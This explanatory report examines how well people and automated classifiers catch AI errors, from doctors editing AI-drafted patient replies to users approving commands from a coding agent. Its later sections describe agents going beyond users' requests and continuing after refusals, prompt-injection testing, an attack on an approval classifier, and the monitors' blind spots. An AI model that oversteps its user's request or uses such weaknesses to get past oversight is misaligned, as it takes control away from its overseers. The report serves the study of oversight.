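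The order of reading probably matters. A doctor who reads the patient's message and forms a view before looking at the draft can compare the draft with that view, while one who starts with the draft may read the message only to see whether it fits the draft. Biro and colleagues list this among their possible explanations and call it functional fixedness, meaning that the doctor fails to see alternatives once the AI's answer seems plausible. Their experiment didn't vary the reading order, so this remains a hypothesis. Persuasive written reasons for a wrong answer could have a similar effect.

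Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were invented, while the notes left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% were serious, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

Doctors can notice gaps when someone asks them to look for problems. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. But such comments can't reveal omissions the physicians overlooked.

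### Why review worked for dictated notes

Clinical review looks much more effective in other evidence. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures, from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, are the shares of notes with at least one such error, meaning one that could plausibly change how someone interprets the note.

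Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the note at every stage.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
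|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came before a doctor looked at the text. Transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%. Doctors then removed about half of the remaining errors, somewhat better than the one third in Biro's experiment. The comparison is rough, since the transcriptionists had already dealt with the easier errors.

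The doctors had an advantage over Biro's participants because they were checking their own account of a patient they had treated. But this can't explain most of the fall in errors, since the transcriptionists had not been at the visit or the operation. They had a recording of what the doctor had said, and their only task was to make the text match it. Biro's participants had nothing equivalent to check against and had to work out for themselves what a good reply would contain.

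The transcriptionists also knew to expect errors. The software's text averaged 37.6 errors per note, and only eight of the 217 notes had none. Many were easy to spot. In one note, the software had turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated". Language models rarely produce such obvious nonsense, so their mistakes are more likely to resemble the ones that reviewers missed in Zhou's study.

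One of those was an omission. A doctor had dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note listed the drug every four hours for pain, which reads normally but changes the instruction. Missing words made up 34.7% of all errors, including trivial ones, in the software's text, 37.7% after the transcriptionists' review and 40.5% in the signed notes. So omissions survived review somewhat more often than other errors, although the difference is small.

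Doctors sometimes left even marked gaps unfilled. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that some doctors reviewed their notes superficially or not at all.

### Edited drafts against doctors' own replies

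A miss rate is weak evidence that drafts make replies worse, because doctors also make mistakes when they write unaided. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) compared answers written with and without AI, using nine eye doctors in India and 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Two other doctors then rated every answer without knowing which method had produced it.

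The raters found the answers that began as drafts more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch. They judged 14 of the latter to be harmful, compared with seven of the answers that doctors had edited directly and five of those the model had revised on instruction. Direct editing was also quicker, taking 28 seconds per answer compared with 52. Part of the advantage may come from length, since answers written from scratch averaged only about 90 characters, roughly a quarter of the length of those in the other two groups.

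The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. They caught some real errors, including a false statement that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation. But one doctor left in advice that patients could wash their hair after one week, although he would have told them to wait two. "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong," he said. He had read the advice and disagreed with it, so neither closer reading nor more knowledge would have changed the outcome. A colleague worried that the drafts would gradually change how doctors think.

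When the doctors edited directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but added new content to only 14 answers. The drafts may already have been complete, or the doctors may have found it easier to cut text than to think of what was missing. The experiment couldn't have detected a missed emergency like the one in Biro's study, because the doctors were answering general questions rather than messages from people describing new symptoms.

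Both results can be true, because drafts may improve the typical reply while doctors overlook the occasional dangerous one. Skitka's students likewise did better overall with an automated aid but worse when it failed. In the cancer simulation, the replies doctors wrote by hand also differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the replies they wrote with a draft's help. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education and less direct action. A doctor who starts from such a draft could send a long, accurate explanation to a patient who needs to come in.

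### What happens to drafts in clinics

Outside experiments, doctors and nurses ignore most drafts. Hu and colleagues found three pilots in working clinics where staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5%, use later rose to 35.8%, after nurses had joined, but staff used only 2.6% of drafts without substantial editing. In a fourth pilot, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. In examples from that pilot, doctors kept the pleasantries and changed the substance, as careful reviewers should.

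*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits. These findings suggest that the danger in Biro's experiment applies to a minority of messages. But low use, like the police supervisors' refusals, doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors, since a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long or too chatty.

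Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied which errors made doctors less likely to use a draft. They used a language model to label the errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics, of which staff had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69. Staff avoided drafts that failed to answer the patient's question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or drew on another patient's data. Some less obvious errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failing to direct a patient to more urgent care and failing to say what to do if symptoms got worse.

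One would expect this pattern if doctors screen drafts for faults they can see, but the evidence for the increases in some errors is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest increase, in missed urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points, which could reflect just one or two messages. The labels are also unreliable. On 100 messages that a physician also reviewed, the model assigned exactly the same error codes as the physician only half the time, and it found errors in 36 messages while the physician found them in 57. The labels also describe the drafts before editing, so staff may have fixed some errors before sending the replies.

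The Dartmouth-led study by Seegmiller and colleagues used 146,000 real conversations between clinicians and 10,105 patients. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and tested them on 700 examples. Another model compared each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician had written, and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete. The study doesn't show how doctors edit drafts in practice, because the hospital did not use AI drafts for live messages.

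By this measure the best models would have reduced editing by 25–26%, and using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have reduced it by 24%. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message with very different content, so heavy editing doesn't mean that a draft was faulty. An unsafe draft may also need only what this kind of measure would count as a small edit, as with the reply about the stomach virus, which lacked one sentence telling the parent to take the child to hospital.

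Trust seems to affect how much clinicians check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, respondents said they verified about 70% of what the AI drafted. Clinicians with more trust in the tools verified less, and those who had come across errors verified more. The survey can't show whether an experienced user could safely skim the unverified 30%.

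Better drafts may reduce checking as well as errors. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written each reply. Drafts from Epic, a widely used medical records system, scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts that the hospital produced with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these drafts would need much less editing. The study didn't measure how many faults the clinicians would have caught, or what happened to any patient.

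## Evaluators given an AI's written reasons

Making an AI give its reasons could help reviewers catch its errors, but it could also make bad advice sound well founded. If the draft about a stomach virus had explained why the child didn't need urgent care, the doctor could have checked that explanation against the symptoms in the parent's message, or could simply have been persuaded by it. In a field experiment on screening new health ventures, the AI's reasons did more to make bad advice convincing than to help evaluators catch errors.

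### Forty-eight proposals, with and without reasons

The MIT Solve platform runs competitions for social ventures and receives hundreds of applications a year. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations, and collected 3,002 decisions. According to the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, the proposals came from MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and the evaluators included experts and non-experts.

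Evaluators decided whether a proposal should go through to the next round. They did this under three conditions: with no AI help, with an AI's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and with that recommendation plus a written rationale. Because the AI's choice was visible in the last two conditions, the main risk was that evaluators would accept it without question.

The conference abstract reports that evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to side with its recommendations. This must mean 19 percentage points. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of a newer version of the paper, reports that evaluators without AI matched its recommendations 54% of the time without seeing them, while evaluators in both AI conditions agreed with them roughly 75% of the time. Adding 19 points to 54% gives 73%, close to the reported 75%, while a relative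 increase of 19% would give only about 64%.

The rationale therefore added little to overall agreement, and its effect was concentrated in rejections. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* cases where the AI recommended rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who also saw a rationale.

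Even a change that large may barely change the overall figure. If such cases made up 5% of all decisions, raising agreement in them from 20% to 60% would add only two percentage points to total agreement. However, Ayoubi's percentages are round numbers from an interview. The AI can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48 proposals, so a few unusually convincing rationales could have produced much of the effect, even with about 63 decisions per proposal.

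Lane and colleagues also report that evaluators in both AI conditions screened proposals better than those without AI. Experts had separately graded all the proposals, and Ayoubi said that evaluators with AI tended to pass those with higher grades and reject those with lower grades. Boussioux told his university that non-experts with AI could judge proposals as effectively as experts. MIT Solve would have made worse choices if it had withheld the AI to protect its evaluators' independence.

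The newer version of the paper is less favourable to the rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". According to Okoone, this version used a panel of four experts as the benchmark for right and wrong decisions. Both versions support giving evaluators a recommendation, and neither finds that adding a rationale improved their decisions. They differ on whether evaluators who saw a rationale did better than evaluators with no AI.

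### When agreement is a fault

*Appropriate reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. You can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether people are doing this or simply deferring to the AI.

Suppose an AI screens 100 proposals and gives the right recommendation on 80. The figures below are invented, except for the first two agreement rates, which roughly match those in the experiment.

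| Condition | Decisions matching right advice (of 80) | Decisions matching wrong advice (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48 | 6 | 54 | 62 |
| Recommendation alone | 68 | 7 | 75 | 81 |
| Recommendation with rationale | 72 | 14 | 86 | 78 |

A decision is correct if it matches right advice or departs from wrong advice, so the first row has 48 + 14 = 62 correct decisions. Showing the recommendation raises agreement by 21, and 20 of those agreements are with right advice. Adding the rationale raises agreement by another 11, but seven of those agreements are with wrong advice.

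Evaluators with the rationale still make 16 more correct decisions than evaluators without AI. But they disagree with only six of the 20 wrong recommendations, while unaided evaluators would have disagreed with 14. Skitka's students showed the same pattern with their automated aid. In this example, if the competition dropped the evaluators and followed the AI every time, it would make 80 correct decisions instead of 78.

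A more accurate AI can hide the problem. Suppose it is right 95 times out of 100, and evaluators follow right advice and wrong advice as often as before. Correct decisions would rise from 84 with the recommendation alone to 87 with the rationale. Anyone measuring only accuracy would conclude that the rationale helps, even though it lowers the share of the AI's errors that evaluators catch from 65% to 30%. The recommendations in the experiment date from 2024, and today's models may well make fewer mistakes.

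The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Okoone reports that the rationales led evaluators to accept fewer bad proposals but reject substantially more good ones. A bank looking for fraud might welcome that tradeoff, since it can release a wrongly flagged payment after a second check. In a competition, a weak proposal that gets through will face more judges, but a strong one that evaluators reject usually isn't reviewed again. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that screening failures are invisible because nobody sees how a rejected idea would have done. It also cites research in which people who said they valued creativity still associated novelty with impracticality. A fluent rationale for rejection could help an evaluator justify a dislike of unfamiliar ideas, and Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional proposals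 with high potential.

### What the reasons did

Lane and colleagues found that agreement depended on how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the criteria for judging a proposal. They suggest that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut to a decision. This is plausible, but it can also be sensible to agree with consistent reasons. If a proposal is weak in every respect, criticism of it will be consistent, and evaluators will be right to reject it.

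The result for wrong rejections is stronger evidence that the text itself swayed people, because the recommendation was the same with and without the rationale. According to the newer paper, as quoted by Wright, the rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found something similar. The AI's explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Participants valued the explanations, but accepted about as much of the AI's advice with them as without them, and were no more confident in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations entirely, so the screen design may partly explain the weak effect.

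Other experiments have also found that explanations do little to help people catch errors:

- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text was.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excluded no effect. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce.
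- Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a figure for its confidence, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The differences among the study's four conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The researchers later dropped the word "persuasion" from their paper and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

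Together, these results give little support to the idea that explanations alone are a safeguard. They also don't show that explanations usually make decisions worse. The drop from 80% to 40% at MIT Solve is much larger than the change in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

Long before language models, psychologists studied how people respond to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked people at a university photocopier if they could go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

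Retellings often leave out what happened when the person had 20 pages. The empty reason then worked no better than none, with 24% agreeing in each case, while the real reason persuaded 42%. People seem to have examined the reason once the favour would inconvenience them. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that the content of a reason mattered too, and that people were less willing to help when the person asking could have avoided the need.

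The parallel with AI rationales is loose, because letting someone use a photocopier is a favour rather than a judgment, and the rationales at MIT Solve had real content. But an evaluator loses nothing personally by rejecting a good proposal, which may make it easier to accept a reason without examining it.

### Reasons a reader can check

Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a proposal for a sensor that monitors vaccine fridges in rural clinics. If it writes, "The team has an appealing vision but lacks the operational maturity that rural health systems demand," an evaluator has nothing definite to look up. If it instead writes, "The sensor costs $400, and the clinics can spend $150 (answers 6 and 9)," the evaluator can turn to answer 6, find that the sensor actually costs $40, and know that the reason for rejection is false.

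*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people work with AI mainly when they make the answer easier to verify. For a single decision, the paper argues, this matters more than *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its answer. The sentence about the $400 sensor would be useful to the evaluator even if the model had recommended rejection for some other reason. A perfectly faithful account of the model's calculations could be useless if it took a week to check.

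This matters because written rationales often do not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Ayoubi said that the text in his experiment was "not really AI explaining itself" but only a rationale for the answer. Such text can still help an evaluator if it points to facts in the proposal.

Checking also has to take less effort than doing the task again. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by working through the passage themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. A reviewer can follow a reference to answer 6 in seconds, but may need longer to test a 200-word argument about operational maturity than to read the proposal.

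A reader's ability to check an AI's reasons depends on what the reader knows. DHInsights reports a study of AI advice on skin conditions in which plausible explanations of unclear features convinced people without medical training. Trained clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, and were more likely to use them to think critically about the case. Expertise may offer less protection where there is no agreed right answer. Boussioux said the experts at MIT Solve examined the AI's suggestions more critically than non-experts did, but ended up agreeing most of the time.

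A checkable reason can still mislead by leaving things out. The sensor might cost $400 as the AI states, but according to answer 12, a charity will pay for it. An evaluator who checked everything the AI cited would confirm the price and reject the proposal. One response is to ask the AI for arguments for and against its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this by measuring what it calls *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. In the invented table above, if following advice counts as judging it correct, false trust is 7 out of 75 (9%) with the recommendation alone and 14 out of 86 (16%) with the rationale. In the paper's experiment, false trust was especially high when people saw only arguments for the AI's answer, and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it.

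Explanations should help people override an AI when it is wrong, but they can increase overrides without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations drew attention to gender and others to factors relevant to the task. People who saw the explanations that drew attention to gender suspected bias and overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate.

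## Command prompts and plans in a coding agent

Someone supervising a *coding agent*, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task, often has a single line of code to judge, whereas evaluators at MIT Solve had a proposal and often a paragraph of reasons. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly all the commands it proposes but reject more than a third of its plans.

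### One command or a whole plan

Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation describes both kinds of request. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and asks the user to approve each one in a *permission prompt*. In plan mode, the agent reads files and explores the project, then writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project's code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let an automated check review the actions that follow, approve it and review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change.

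Suppose Lena asks an agent to free up space on her company's server, and it asks to run `rm -r exports/2023`, which deletes a folder. Lena can read the whole command without learning whether the company has another copy of those files. If it doesn't, destroying the only copy is an unstated decision. The agent could have written a plan instead: "Delete the 2023 customer exports (40 GB). There is no backup. Keep everything from 2024 onwards." Lena could then ask for a backup before approving the plan.

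A plan helps only if it contains that sentence. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a plan cover the intended outcome, what it excludes, every file or system that will change, any effects outside the project and a way to recover. A plan that said only "Clear out exports that are no longer needed" would tell Lena no more than the command does. Long plans can hide a decision among other details. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing plans, notes that they can contain many changes and assumptions without indicating which ones need the developer's attention, so a decision may go unread. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do, although some developers treat it as proof of what the agent did.

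### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, refusals fell from 70 per 1,000 prompts to 30.

Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate of 97% suggests that many users click through by reflex. As with the Utah judges, the rate alone can't show this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 10 are dangerous:

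| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped (of 10) | Safe commands refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses the wrong ones | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these commands, more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer who approves 97% may have caught every dangerous command or none. The approval rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less attentive or because the agent began to propose better commands.

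The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

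The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

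The danger was in plain view, so most testers either didn't take in what they were approving or didn't think it worth refusing. The second explanation is plausible here because testers in a disposable environment had no files of their own to lose, and they might have refused the same command at work. Anthropic says it paid the testers, but not how much or whether they earned anything for catching a bad command. If they were rewarded for finishing quickly, they also had an incentive to click "approve".

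The company doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, or how many auto mode would have blocked. In its March tests on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, auto mode's classifier, the model that checks actions, wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If that rate and the 89% held for the 1,000 commands in the table, auto mode would block about nine of the 10 dangerous commands and about four safe ones. It would approve about 98.7% of all commands, a higher share than users approve, and catch far more of the dangerous ones than the testers did.

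Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue and the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people as they tired. Unless the vendor chose when to show that prompt at random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

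People have done much better in experiments where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The reported results imply that participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven, slightly more than the 54% blocked when a model reviewed the actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all requests were unsafe, and volunteers with an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of those.

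The tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's testers. Still, a reviewer who has just refused a bad request has more reason to read the next one than someone who has seen dozens of harmless requests. Yan's result also shows that automated review doesn't always beat human approval, since the outcome depends on the model, the reviewers and how often something is wrong.

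### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, just under half believed they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

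The interviews suggest some reasons. One practitioner said that approving requests manually "really is exhausting". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of what its user wants, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

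In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Being selective is a sensible way to cope with too many prompts, but these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers approved most commands that were clearly dangerous.

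A second survey found that developers who carefully review an agent's code may not review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Chance could easily produce that difference. An agent's action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards is no substitute for reviewing the action.

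Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Skitka's students likewise didn't check more closely after a general warning.

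### Why people reject more plans

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The company takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but several other factors could produce the same gap.

Rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. Users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so a user who wants only one change presumably counts as rejecting it. Refusing a command stops that command but may leave the agent free to pursue the same end in another way. After one of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. If he had been reviewing a plan, he could have turned down the whole approach.

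A plan's length could matter just as much. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a command. The user would accept all 16 steps with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, and so reject 39% of such plans. Real objections aren't independent, and many plans are shorter, but the example shows that a gap this large could arise even if people examined each step of a plan no more closely than they examine a command.

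Plans may also be wrong more often, at least from the user's point of view. An agent writes its plan when it knows least about what the user wants. In Wu's survey, developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user can spot the first three problems in a plan before any work begins.

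People also seem to see planning as their job and choosing commands as the agent's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and determine who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Someone who has left the method to the agent may have no opinion on a command, and therefore no reason to refuse it.

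Plans also come up less often than commands, so reviewers can give each one more attention. Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to decide on every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

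The most hopeful explanation is that a plan shows the decision better, and Hossain's experiment offers some support for it. The experiment split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of an approval screen, and each version handled 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
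| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, but reviewers took twice as long and refused a few more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising those facts around the consequence brought a further gain small enough to be due to chance. Although these screens were not plans, a good plan supplies much the same information, including what the user asked for and what the consequences will be.

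Separating these explanations would require showing some users a bad decision in a plan and others the same decision in a command prompt, then comparing how often each group catches it. Anthropic has published no catch rate for plans, so, as with the police supervisors' refusals, we can't tell whether these rejections include most of the faulty plans or few of them.

### Automated approval becomes the default

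Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Users can still switch to Manual mode.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

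The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because a persuasive justification could lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, much as the written rationales swayed evaluators at MIT Solve. When the company put them back, along with the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a test set of real cases.

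The main argument for the new default is that it replaces a check that was barely working. Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and a model graded the harm.

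Anthropic also had outside firms test auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

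In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't keep people safe. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Less than three weeks later, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

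In March, Willison (2026) had argued for a different safeguard, a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict the agent's access to files and the network. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody recognises a command as dangerous. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need the access that a sandbox removes.

Auto mode's record on real cases is also worse than its 89%. In the March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had actually gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August comparison was with typical reviewers, so it doesn't show that careful reviewers should switch to auto mode.

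Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells access to Claude Code, and an agent that stops less often can do more work for paying customers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. According to the August announcement, business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests*, which are code changes submitted for others to review. Those customers chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the increase.

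This interest is a reason to want outside replication, especially of the experiment with testers, which Anthropic commissioned and reported itself. It doesn't make the findings wrong. Cursor, a rival with the same incentive, launched a similar feature. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak gave the same reason for it, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

Longer runs could also cancel some of the safety gain, because an agent that does more has more chances to do harm. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 116. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode as under manual approval for the same number to get through. That wide margin would shrink if real users are more careful than the testers were, or auto mode misses more in practice than it did in the experiment.

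Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. This leaves him with few enough prompts that he can read them, and they cover the work where a mistake would do the most damage. Someone who approves a plan and lets auto mode handle the rest may review no other decision before the agent finishes.

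## Code changes written by AI agents

When an agent works on a task without stopping for approval, the finished code may be the first thing a person reviews. Yet most of the code changes that agents submit to popular open-source projects have no recorded human review. In one experiment, programmers checking an agent's code fixed only 39% of the faults that automated checks had missed.

### How a code change reaches its reviewer

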